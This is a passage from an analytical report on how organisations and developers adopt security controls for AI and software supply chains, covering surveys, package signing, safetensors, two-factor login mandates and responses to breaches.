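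One pattern in Kroll's data seems to conflict with the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which organisations with more mitigations were more likely to have seen a circumvention. In Kroll's data, 89% of companies with very low cyber maturity reported an incident, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Good security may well have prevented incidents at the mature companies. But a manager who has just dealt with an incident may also rate the company's maturity lower, and neither survey recorded whether the security or the incident came first.

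Kroll asked what keeps companies from investing more in AI security, and 90% of respondents named some barrier. Three answers together made up 40% of the barriers: no clear return on the investment, executives who don't understand the risk, and a belief that present measures are sufficient. If managers were holding back because they couldn't see the benefit, one would expect them to cite an unclear return. But that answer accounts for only part of the 40%, so it can't be the main obstacle for most of these companies, at least in their own view.

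### Policies and rehearsals in 2026

An incident response exercise is a rehearsal, in which staff work through an imagined incident and find out what they would do. ISACA asked about such exercises in its 2026 survey of cybersecurity professionals. Hinton (2026), in *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, gives the worldwide and European results, and The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans* gives those for India:

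| | Worldwide | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Over 1,800 | 494 | 147 |
| No AI incident exercise so far | 64% | 71% | 49% |
| Regular AI exercises | 8% | 5% | 21% |
| Helped to write AI policy | 56% | 60% | 52% |

Infosecurity Magazine reported the European figure of 71% as if it applied to organisations in general. Worldwide, the figure is 64%, and another 17% of respondents said their organisations included AI incidents in broader exercises.

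Europeans were the most likely to have helped with a policy and the least likely to have rehearsed an incident, while in India it was the other way round. The Indian sample is small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the companies may differ in size and industry across regions. Still, these figures are a reason not to assume that an organisation with a written policy is prepared.

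The Europeans did not rehearse more either, although more of them expected an attack. Hinton reports that 54% of them expected a cyberattack within a year, compared with 45% of respondents worldwide. Grosse and colleagues found more mitigations among people who expected an attack, but they compared individual respondents. The same pattern could exist within each region without appearing in a comparison between regions.

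The exercises don't measure readiness for attacks on models very well. Of those that organisations ran, 24% covered the exposure of sensitive data through AI systems, 23% covered phishing or fraud carried out with AI, and 21% covered misuse by employees. A company could rehearse all three and still not know how to respond to a poisoned model.

ISACA's separate poll on AI shows a similar gap between written policies and working procedures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk*, 38% of respondents had a comprehensive AI policy and 30% a limited one, but only 20% said their organisation had a process for shutting down or overriding an AI system that went wrong. Some of the policies probably cover only which tools employees may use. A company can write such a policy without involving an engineer, whereas a shutdown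 process requires someone to find out what depends on the system and test switching it off.

A lack of skills may be part of the explanation. Hinton notes that in the ISACA survey that asked about exercises, 45% of respondents named the secure operation of language models as a skill that cybersecurity staff lacked, up from 33% a year earlier, and 58% said their team was understaffed.

*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey that asked more directly about controls. Zeltser and Sounil Yu, both security specialists, received over 300 responses through an open web link, so the respondents selected themselves. Respondents most often protected AI with the general security tools they already had. Products made specifically for AI security came last, behind both the features built into AI and cloud services and the controls that companies had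 built themselves. An organisation without a dedicated AI control may therefore still have some protection, although its existing tools may not cover what is new about AI.

The biggest gaps concerned AI agents, systems that choose their own steps and use other software to carry them out. Dedicated controls were least common for the software that connects an agent to its tools, the data that flows through the agent as it works, and the credentials it uses. Yet when Zeltser and Yu asked people about their biggest worries, they most often named the data and the credentials. These respondents knew about the danger, so ignorance can't explain the gap. Zeltser mentions the pressure on security staff to support the introduction of agents. People may also worry about these things because nothing protects them yet.

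Responsibility for AI security was also often unclear. The head of security or a central security team had primary responsibility for AI security decisions in fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said that several leaders shared responsibility with no main owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not decided who was responsible. Organisations that had not decided were about twice as likely to have no dedicated controls for AI as those in which the head of security was responsible.

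Zeltser sensibly recommends that an organisation without an owner for these decisions start by choosing one. This fits what Mink and colleagues heard from practitioners who each thought the job belonged to somebody else. But the group contained only about 40 people, and a company might have neither an owner nor a control simply because it has just begun to use AI. Appointing someone at such a company would not achieve much unless that person also had the time and money to put controls in place.

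## What software and model registries record

Registries keep dated records of what developers uploaded, so researchers can count how many used a control and see whether the number changed after an attack or a new rule, without relying on what people remember or are willing to admit in a survey. The records mostly concern controls that protect users against packages and models that an attacker has tampered with. They don't include developers' reasons or private work such as red-teaming or restricting access to unreleased weights.

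### Signing at four registries

A developer who signs a package uses a secret key to compute a signature from the package's contents, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the package, the signature and the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the package and that nobody has changed it since. A signature on a model's weights could reveal that someone had swapped them after release, but not that they already contained a backdoor when the developer signed them.

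Most of the benefit of signing goes to users, while the developer has to create a key, keep it safe, publish its public half and renew it before it expires. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) examined how often developers signed what they published between 2015 and 2023. They counted package files on Maven Central (for Java) and PyPI (for Python), versions of packaged programs on Docker Hub, and commits (recorded sets of changes) on Hugging Face, the main registry for machine learning models. To follow changes over time, they included only packages and models with at least five versions or commits.

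| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Played down from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, developers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and 296 of those signatures were valid. A valid signature gives limited protection because signed and unsigned changes can alternate within the same model. Hugging Face also does not share the public keys, so users have to trust it to check whether a signature is valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues add that many people who upload models are researchers with little incentive to follow secure engineering practices.

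Maven Central and PyPI used the same signing method, so its difficulty can't explain why Maven Central's signing rate was almost 500 times PyPI's. Java and Python developers may differ in other ways, but PyPI's history also suggests that policy matters. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell significantly over the next six months. Docker Hub's rate also changed significantly in those months, although PyPI's website should have had no influence there, so some of the significant changes must have had other causes.

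Maven Central's signing requirement did not ensure that signatures were usable. In 2023, only about 71% of its files had a signature that Schorlemmer and colleagues could verify, mostly because keys had expired or were missing. This is a strict measure of adoption because it counts an expired key as a failure even if the key was valid when the developer signed. The conference reviewers objected to this. Over the whole study, only 16.8% of signatures with expired keys were made after the key expired. If the same was true in 2023, about 85% of signatures were good when developers made them.

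Docker Hub got a perfect score because its tool does not let anyone upload a bad signature, so the researchers counted every signature they found as valid. Preventing mistakes is an advantage, but it did not lead many people to sign. Students in the password experiments likewise ignored their framework's built-in protection when nobody asked them for security.

Developers were much more likely to sign a version of a package if an earlier version had been signed. On Docker Hub, the chance that a version was signed was 2.5% overall, but 88% if an earlier version had a signature. On Hugging Face, the figures were 0.07% and 15%. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that getting started is the hard part, but the developers who sign may just be more inclined to do so. If 2% of developers always signed and the rest never did, the rate would rise from 2% to 100% after a first signature, even if signing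 never became easier. A registry that helped everyone through their first signature might therefore get much less repeat signing than these figures suggest.

### Signing after well-known attacks

Schorlemmer and colleagues concluded that neither attacks nor standards had a noticeable effect on how often developers sign their software, although they had expected signing to increase after developers learned of major attacks. They listed about 15 events, including changes of registry policy, government guidance and new industry standards, and compared daily signing rates in the six months before and after an event. Two of the best-known events were the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in a company's software updates, and the discovery a year later of a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java package.

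The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. To avoid false positives, Schorlemmer and colleagues first looked at graphs of a separate sample and tested only the changes that seemed promising. They report tests for four events at every registry except Hugging Face, which had too few signatures. The four do not include Log4j or the standards, for which they found only that no change stood out on a graph.

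The change in signing rates after the SolarWinds attack was close to statistically significant at two registries, Maven Central and Docker Hub. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value at both was 0.021, above the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01 but below the usual 0.05. The differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.14 and 0.12, compared with 0.39 for an update of Docker Hub's website in 2019. The evidence may also be weaker than the p-values suggest, because signing rates on neighbouring days are unlikely to be independent. A small reaction to SolarWinds is therefore possible, and the test would have missed any reaction that took longer than six months.

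A large and lasting increase in signing after the SolarWinds attack and the Log4j flaw is much less plausible, since 99% of Docker Hub's versions still had no signature in 2023. But signing would not have prevented either one. The SolarWinds attackers added their code before the company signed its update, so the malicious version had a valid signature, and the Log4j flaw was an accidental programming error. A developer who understood this had no particular reason to start signing. Maven Central's signing rate was already too high to rise much, and PyPI was discouraging signatures at the time.

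The theft of data from Docker Hub in April 2019 is a fairer test. Over 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, but signing barely changed in the following months. It rose at the start of 2020, after the website update, which showed more information about each version. Schorlemmer and colleagues think the update encouraged signing, although it was not mainly about signatures. All these attacks hit the registry or someone else's product, so the results don't contradict the link that Grosse and colleagues found between an organisation's own exposure and its defences.

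### Signing without keys

Problems with public keys caused over 99% of the signing failures at Maven Central and PyPI in 2023. Sigstore, a newer signing service, removes most of the work of managing keys. Developers sign in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and receive a certificate that soon expires, so they have no long-lived key to lose. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's release in 2021. This count doesn't measure how many developers used Sigstore, because one automated project can produce thousands of signatures.

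In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found at least one signature of this kind for 43% of the packages he sampled on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and 40% of those on PyPI. These figures aren't comparable with PyPI's earlier 0.2%, because he chose packages that release new versions regularly and counted a package if even one release was signed. Still, they suggest that far more developers sign when the software that publishes their releases can do it for them.

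On Maven Central, by contrast, only about 0.1% of releases had the new kind of signature. The registry already requires the old kind, and hardly any developers add the optional new one. A mandate can therefore spread one control widely but do little to spread a better one that comes later.

Signatures help only if users check them. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, has offered a setting, off by default, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release had. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public projects that had switched it on, and measured how often it blocked packages. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. A single release caused 14 of the 16 failures. It was a legitimate security fix that a developer had published by hand for an older version of a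 package called semver, and 994 projects had made an exception for that release.

The setting gave modest protection. In a census of malicious releases on npm, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any earlier evidence for the setting to compare. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The setting flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases in these attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding the missing evidence. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41.

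A team that had left the signature check off would therefore have lost little if it waited a day before installing anything new. The developers of pnpm seem to have reached a similar view. From version 11, pnpm waits a day by default, though it allows a newer release if nothing older will do, and the signature check remains optional. Waiting works because somebody else usually discovers the attack within hours. If every user waited, discovery would depend on whoever examines new releases without installing them in real products.

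### Model files that can run code

A trained model has to be saved to a file before anyone can share it. Python's usual format, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python carries out these instructions when a program loads the file, and they can import and call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add an instruction that deletes the user's files or steals passwords, and leave the rest intact so that the model still loads. The added instruction takes effect when the file is loaded, even if the user never runs the model.

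Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program reads the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. However, the file can't include the model's architecture or custom code, so the user needs to get these elsewhere. The format also doesn't protect against data poisoning, because a backdoor in the weights is stored as numbers like the rest of the model.

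To speed up the move to safetensors, Hugging Face built a tool that converts a model and sends its owner a request to add the new file. Anyone can use the tool on any public model. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) followed 1,032 model repositories (folders that hold a model's files and their history) that predated the format and were still changing in 2024. About 400 of them adopted safetensors, but very few owners converted a model on their own initiative. Of the commits that added the new files, 95.7% came from accepting one of the tool's requests.

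Casey and colleagues also collected about 43,600 of the tool's requests from Hugging Face. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open, but the acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. The researchers suspect that developers distrust the tool or don't want it. Many owners may instead have abandoned their models or never read the requests, which often came from strangers. The higher adoption among the 1,032 repositories that were still active fits this explanation.

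Some owners had good reasons to hesitate. Only 27 requests drew comments from two or more people, and the main concern in these was whether the converted model still worked properly. A few developers reported corrupted files or worse results. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service, because the service had to load the unsafe file to convert it.

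Safetensors files are safer than pickle files and also load faster, an advantage most preventive controls lack. When one developer asked what the format was for, another replied that it was mainly for speed, not precaution. Hugging Face's staff, by contrast, stressed the danger of pickle files. Developers who switch only for faster loading still get the protection, so adoption figures can't be used to tell how many would have switched for safety alone.

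Of the repositories that accepted a conversion, 98.7% also kept the old file. This helps users with older software, but an attacker could tamper with the old file and an unsuspecting user could load it. Removing the old file is harder than adding a safe one, because other people's programs may depend on it.

### Continued downloads and a safer default

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured pickle use in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. At the last point, 44.9% still contained a pickle file. These repositories had 2.1 billion downloads a month, and that number was rising two and a half years after the release of safetensors.

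That figure overstates the danger. About 1.7 billion of the downloads came from repositories that offered both formats, and the counts don't show which file each user loaded. The remaining downloads, roughly 400 million, came from repositories with only pickle files. These included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel together still had over 500 pickle-only models. Security researchers have warned about the format since 2011, and companies of this size almost certainly know about the problem. They may have judged that converting old models wasn't worth the trouble, since a company risks little by loading its own files.

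PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, protects users without relying on model owners to act. In November 2022 it added a restricted mode for loading pickle files that allows only a short list of functions its developers consider safe. Users had to turn the mode on at first, but it became the default about two years later in version 2.6, so even people who had never heard of pickle attacks got the protection when they updated PyTorch.

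The new default stopped some harmless models from loading. Kellas and colleagues analysed 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that needed a forbidden function. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The makers of flair, a text-analysis library, responded by turning off the protection in their code. Anyone who loads a model with flair therefore loses the safer default without choosing to, and may not know it.

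Defaults can thus fail when they get in the way of ordinary work, just as a strict access rule may lead engineers to share a password. This default still suited about 85% of the repositories, a far better result than the conversion requests achieved. Kellas and colleagues propose a more flexible alternative that analyzes each library's code to identify the functions its models need. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, so it too would reject about one harmless model in five.

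### Problems that developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied public discussions among people who work on AI projects. They trained a classifier to find posts about security on Hugging Face and GitHub, bringing the total to 312,868 posts. They then read a sample and sorted 753 posts by problem and solution. They defined security broadly, and the most common problem was software that crashed because its parts were incompatible. But they also found 85 reports of files being loaded unsafely, the danger that safetensors removes.

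| Area | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| Outside packages, tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Problems and solutions don't match one to one, since a single post can contain several problems and a software fix can solve a problem with a model. Even so, there are strikingly few solutions for data. Developers can usually fix a known flaw in a package by installing a newer version, but they have no such routine remedy for phishing links in a training set. The six recorded solutions for data were about keeping it confidential, not about keeping tampered examples out. Some neglect of defences against data poisoning may therefore stem more from a lack of usable defences than from the delay before they bring any benefit. The low count of data problems does not show that poisoning is rare, since it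 can go unnoticed.

Nguyen and colleagues also found unsafe settings that developers had left unchanged or chosen without understanding them. Users of ComfyUI, a program for generating images, had copied a startup command that opened the program to the internet. According to one post, this exposed more than 1,000 copies to a possible takeover. By contrast, one project changed its installation so that the program no longer ran with full control of its environment, and contributors to a popular Hugging Face library proposed blocking pickle files unless the user deliberately allowed them.

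### Compulsory two-factor login

Two-factor login is a simple access control that requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key. It stops an attacker who has only a stolen password. Anyone who takes over a developer's account can publish a malicious version of a package to all its users, so two-factor login again protects many people besides the developer who has to use it.

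The platforms started with the accounts that could do the most damage if hijacked. By 2021, npm required two-factor login from maintainers of the 100 most depended-on packages, according to *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021). GitHub had enrolled all npm publishers in an extra login check by the time it announced, in *Software security starts with the developer* (2022), that everyone who contributed code on GitHub would need two-factor login by the end of 2023.

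GitHub began enforcing its two-factor login rule in March 2023. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year complied. Use of two-factor login among all active contributors, many of whom did not yet have to use it, rose by 54%. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20%, for example, would rise to about 31%. The 95% covers only a selected group who risked losing access if they did not comply, and most other users may still have had only a password.

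Support tickets about two-factor login fell by a third at GitHub, which had expected them to rise. Tickets about locked accounts that needed substantial staff time fell by 54%, as GitHub automated much of the recovery process. The company had spent a year on research and design before the rollout, and it asked users to check their settings 28 days after setup. GitHub published these figures in a post in which it urged other platforms to follow, and they exclude the cost of the preparation. A small registry could not count on the same savings.

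PyPI had much less money and staff. It had supported two-factor login since 2019, and in July 2022 it announced that it would require it for the most downloaded 1% of projects. Google paid for 4,000 hardware keys to give away. Chainguard, a security company, reported in *We applaud PyPI steps to make Python more secure* that nearly 2,000 maintainers had opted in within days. SoS-VO's *PyPI Mandates 2FA for Critical Projects, Developer Pushes Back* describes a developer who deleted his popular project and republished it so that it would no longer count as critical.

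PyPI's administrators had their own reason to want the requirement, because a very small group of volunteers handled reports of stolen accounts and each one could be an emergency. PyPI (2023) expected the requirement to make such thefts much rarer and account recovery routine. A registry with hundreds of thousands of accounts sees thefts regularly and spends staff time on them, so it has better evidence of the risk than an individual developer and a stronger incentive to reduce it. This may be why registries imposed the requirement when many of their users had not chosen the control themselves.

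PyPI extended its two-factor authentication (2FA) requirement in stages. In August 2023, it applied the rule to new users, who could still log in and download packages without a second factor but could not manage a project (PyPI, 2023). Fiedler (2024) announced in *2FA Required for PyPI* that, from 1 January 2024, the rule covered everyone who wanted to upload files or manage projects, but not other users.

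Three months later, PyPI found signs that attackers were trying passwords stolen from other websites. PyPI (2024) cancelled its earlier verification of 370,000 email addresses, 56% of the total, because it considered the accounts at risk. Many of these accounts probably belonged to people who had not returned since the rule took effect. A requirement that applies when someone next uploads a file does not protect an account its owner has forgotten. An attacker with the password might even be able to set up the second factor.

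The platforms' figures show that people adopted two-factor login, but neither GitHub nor Fiedler gives the number of stolen accounts before and after. Two-factor login also doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a publishing token, a code that lets a program upload releases without anyone logging in. In six of the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the attacker had stolen only such a token. PyPI now recommends that developers replace these tokens with a system in which the registry recognises a project's automated release process, so there is no lasting code to steal.

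## What firms and households do after a loss

The attacks that barely changed signing rates had hit registries or other companies' products. A company that has lost its own data might react more strongly. Researchers have tested this by comparing changes at breached companies with changes at other companies over the same period. Their samples cover companies in general rather than machine learning teams.

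### Hiring after a data breach

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) combined American breach notices with a database of online job adverts. It compared 1,435 breached organisations with about 88,000 others, from six months before the breach was announced to six months after. A breach raised the chance that an organisation advertised at least one cybersecurity job in a given month by 2.1 percentage points. The effect was 1.3 points in the first three months after the announcement and 3.4 points in the next three.

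For every hundred breached companies, about two more than usual were advertising for security staff in a given month. This measure would not capture an increase at large companies that advertise such jobs every month. But the number of adverts also rose only modestly, by about 0.4 a month at companies that averaged 3.2. Adverts for unrelated jobs did not increase, so the companies were probably not just growing.

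Bana and colleagues used a broad definition of cybersecurity workers that included database administrators and computer systems analysts. When they instead counted adverts that asked for specific security skills, such as detecting intrusions, the increase was 1.6 points.

Breached companies also became 2.1 points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff, who mostly deal with the consequences of a breach. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches*, a later summary of the research, adds that companies recruited public relations staff sooner than security staff. One reason may be that the results of public relations work are easier to see.

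Companies shifted their hiring from lawyers and public relations towards security when a breach caused a sharp rise in news coverage and online searches. The size of the breach alone doesn't explain this. Among breaches that exposed no more than a million records, Bana and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between the number of records lost and the amount of coverage. Coverage may still reflect something else about a breach, such as how embarrassing the data was.

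The weak response may be rational for the company. Bana and colleagues cite a review by Richardson and colleagues, who found that, apart from a few catastrophes, a breach typically lowered a listed company's share value by 0.3% for a short time. They also cite a survey in which only 11% of people stopped dealing with a company after a breach. If customers bear most of the harm and stay anyway, Gordon and Loeb's model predicts that the company will not spend much more on security than before.

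*Learning from Digital Failures?*, a study of 8,760 listed American firms, found that a breach made firms more likely to replace their chief technology officer and to sell subsidiaries unrelated to their main business. The sales reduced later breaches, but replacing the technology chief had no significant effect. Chief executives seem to fare better. Daniele Bianchi, a finance researcher at Warwick Business School, says in COVER's *Firms pay bosses more and shareholders less after a cybersecurity breach* that firms typically respond by investing more in their existing chief executive. He sees this as an attempt to fix structural flaws, but higher pay is poor evidence that a board is giving security more attention.

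### What ransomware victims bought

Job adverts reveal little about which controls a company adds. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the security products of 102 American organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. In such attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers matched each victim with an organisation of similar size in the same narrow industry with no known attack, and compared the products both groups had in 2018 and 2022.

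| Average coverage | Victims, 2018 | Victims, 2022 | Others, 2018 | Others, 2022 | Extra increase for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Product categories (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |

The five functions are identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. The core categories are firewalls, controls on who can log in to what, protection for individual computers, and systems that collect and analyse security logs. All three differences are statistically significant. The total number of products also grew faster among victims, but that difference could be due to chance.

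The two groups had almost the same coverage in 2018, which makes it more plausible that the attacks caused the later difference. The product database changed its classification between the two years, so the measured growth within either group is unreliable, but the change should have affected both groups alike. Some comparison firms may also have had attacks they did not disclose, in which case the true effect is larger.

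Hajizada and colleagues conclude that victims also moved towards the largest suppliers and towards "platform" suppliers, which sell several kinds of security product. The averages don't support the conclusion about platform suppliers very strongly. In 2022, victims used an average of 7.31 products from these suppliers, and non-victims used 7.25. Victims' use grew faster largely because they started with fewer products, 0.76 compared with 1.04.

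Victims therefore added new kinds of security rather than only buying more of what they already had. The data do not record how the attackers got in, so we can't tell whether victims also strengthened the control that had failed. A victim breached through a stolen password, for example, may well have bought better login controls along with everything else.

Bana and colleagues' results suggest that companies take some account of what went wrong when they hire after a breach. Hacks, malware and card fraud raised the chance of a cybersecurity job advert by 3.6 percentage points, while losing paper records or portable devices had no effect. After breaches in general, companies looked for security analysts, systems analysts, and database and network administrators, but not for network designers. Bana and colleagues interpret this as a preference for detecting threats over preventing them, but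 that is debatable because administrators also do preventive work, such as deciding who may open a database.

After an attack, a machine learning team could easily buy a broad range of security products without fixing its own weak point. The ransomware study covered only general security products. Better login controls would help if someone had stolen the team's model weights with an employee's password. But if someone had poisoned its training data, the team could buy products in all four core categories and still train its next model on unchecked data.

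Firms also have to find the money to respond to a breach. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, compared breached firms with similar firms and found that IT spending became more intensive after a breach, while investment in new technology fell. Firms that valued innovation highly cut their new investment less. A breach can so put the security team in conflict with people who want to build something new, and those people have a reason to argue for a return to normal once the alarm has passed.

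### Other people's losses

The ransomware data also provide a rough test of whether firms learn from attacks on others. The comparison firms were in the same kind of business as the victims, yet their average coverage of the core categories hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. They added products in other categories, but there is no evidence linking those purchases to attacks on their competitors. In the hiring study, the comparison group would have included any competitors that reacted to a breach, which would make the effect on breached companies look smaller than it was.

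Flood insurance allows a much better comparison between one's own loss and other people's. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked the number of flood insurance policies per person in American communities before and after large regional floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy, almost all buyers do so voluntarily, and a flood doesn't raise their premium. A jump in the number of policies is therefore a good sign that people have become more worried about floods.

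The number of insurance policies in flooded communities rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its level before the flood a year later. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, it rose by about a third as much.

Television coverage seems to explain most of the reaction in communities that weren't flooded. Local stations carried three times as many stories about floods when one hit their area. Once Gallagher accounted for television markets, being close to the flood made little difference. People also reacted as much to a flood in a town whose flood history was unlike their own as to one in a town with a similar history, although they could learn less about their own risk from it.

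Machine learning teams may respond to news coverage in the same way. A widely reported theft could lead a team to protect weights that nobody would want to steal. The same team could overlook the poisoning of a dataset much like its own because only a technical journal reported it. But a security engineer can find out how an attack worked and whether it would work on the team's own system. This takes more effort than watching the local news, and it is possible only if the victim publishes the details.

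### How long caution lasts

The rise in flood insurance shrank steadily after the first year, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it statistically from zero. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with ones that did, the rise lasted six years. Communities that flooded again went through the same rise and fall.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with a careful estimate of the risk. Most communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood should change the estimate very little. If a policy was worth buying the year after the flood, it was probably worth buying nine years later too, since neither the risk nor the price had changed much. But premiums were about 30–40% higher than expected damage for most homeowners, so some who let their policies lapse may have been correcting an overreaction.

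Gallagher considers two main explanations for the decline. Residents may forget past floods, or they may move away and be replaced by people who never saw one. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed near its higher level in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers matter. But counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from those with few. A machine learning team that has doubled in size since its last incident has the same problem if only the members who were there at the time remember why the access rules exist.

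Companies can lose their caution too. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents and tested their theory on drug companies. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get a regulator's approval, and having to add a new warning to a drug's label. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing, but their caution declined over time.

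Haunschild and colleagues argue that firms swing between safety and other goals because they can't give both their full attention. They say firms forget about safety because of staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without an error. Patent applications are an imperfect measure of attention, though, because a company that has just withdrawn a profitable drug may file fewer patents when it has less money for research.

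The fall in patents resembles the fall in new technology investment that Wang and colleagues found after data breaches. In both cases, the reaction to an error seems to reduce work on new projects.

### Do failures really teach?

A better-known study, Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), suggests that lessons from failure last. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, it examined more than 4,600 space launches from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, and found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, organisations kept an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, after five years they would still have 56% of the lessons from a failure and almost nothing from a success.

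*Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) describes a near miss that taught NASA little. Insulation broke off the shuttle Atlantis during a launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. When insulation later broke off Columbia, the shuttle was destroyed and its seven crew members died. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

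The statistical result is much less secure than this story. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that the usual method in such research can find learning where there is none. Researchers use the numbers of earlier successes and failures to predict whether an attempt will fail. Each run of successes between failures ends with a failure, so within a run, failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. To fit the data as a whole, the model offsets this apparent rise by estimating that past failures make the next one less likely.

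Bennett and Snyder tested the standard method of measuring learning from failure on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The method wrongly estimated that each past failure reduced the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, three times the actual risk. When they applied an improved method to liver transplants, they found little evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failed operation made another more likely.

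Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this approach. They did not reanalyse it, and they acknowledge that additional controls can weaken the problem, so the launch result may still be right. But the 89% and 34% should not be used to predict how long a security team will remember an incident. The committee that gave their paper an award goes further in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), concluding that interviews and fieldwork, which mostly find that organisations fail to learn, are more informative here than large samples analysed without a correction.

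### Why a stolen model is not a flood

A company may learn much more about its own risk from a breach than a household learns from a flood, because flood maps already show most of the household's risk. In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, one successful attack can justifiably raise a team's estimate of its own weakness from 2% to 26%. Spending more on security after an attack is therefore more likely to be a sensible correction than buying more insurance after a flood. Cutting some of that spending later can also be sensible if the team has fixed the weakness.

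Companies may also pay more attention than households to the size of a loss. Gallagher found that insurance rose as much after cheap floods as after expensive ones, but Hajizada and colleagues cite research in which firms invested more after costlier breaches and after breaches that outsiders had discovered. A machine learning team that finds a poisoned model itself and quietly retrains it may therefore change less than one that hears about the problem from a customer.

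Firms and households react in these ways only if they notice the loss. Floods and failed rockets are obvious, and ransomware criminals announce themselves because they want to be paid. But a team that never discovers that its weights were stolen will behave as if no theft had happened.

How quickly the response fades probably also depends on the control. Flood insurance lapses unless the homeowner pays again each year. The ransomware victims still had broader protection in 2022, two or three years after the attacks, perhaps because companies often keep a product until someone decides to remove it. However, a database of products can't show whether anyone still reads the alerts. For a machine learning team, a yearly red-team exercise is more like flood insurance, since a manager has to approve the cost every time. A rule that restricts access to the weights can stay in force without a new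 decision, although engineers may weaken it by granting repeated exceptions.

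## What mandates change

A manager can drop next year's red-team exercise after a quiet year, unless a law, regulator, customer or platform requires it. Maven Central's signing mandate got nearly everyone to sign, but over a quarter of the signatures were invalid. Laws on data breaches and hospital records are a better test of whether mandates also improve security, because researchers can track thefts and breaches afterwards.

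### A penalty with a date

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control costs a team $100,000 a year and cuts its yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 1%. The control prevents an average of $40,000 in losses a year, less than it costs, so the team should do without it. Then a new law requires the control, and inspectors visit one team in ten each year and fine any team without it $1 million. Going without the control now adds an expected $140,000 a year in losses and fines, so the team should buy it. The fine is also easier to imagine than an attack, because the law applies from a known date and managers can read about companies that have paid.

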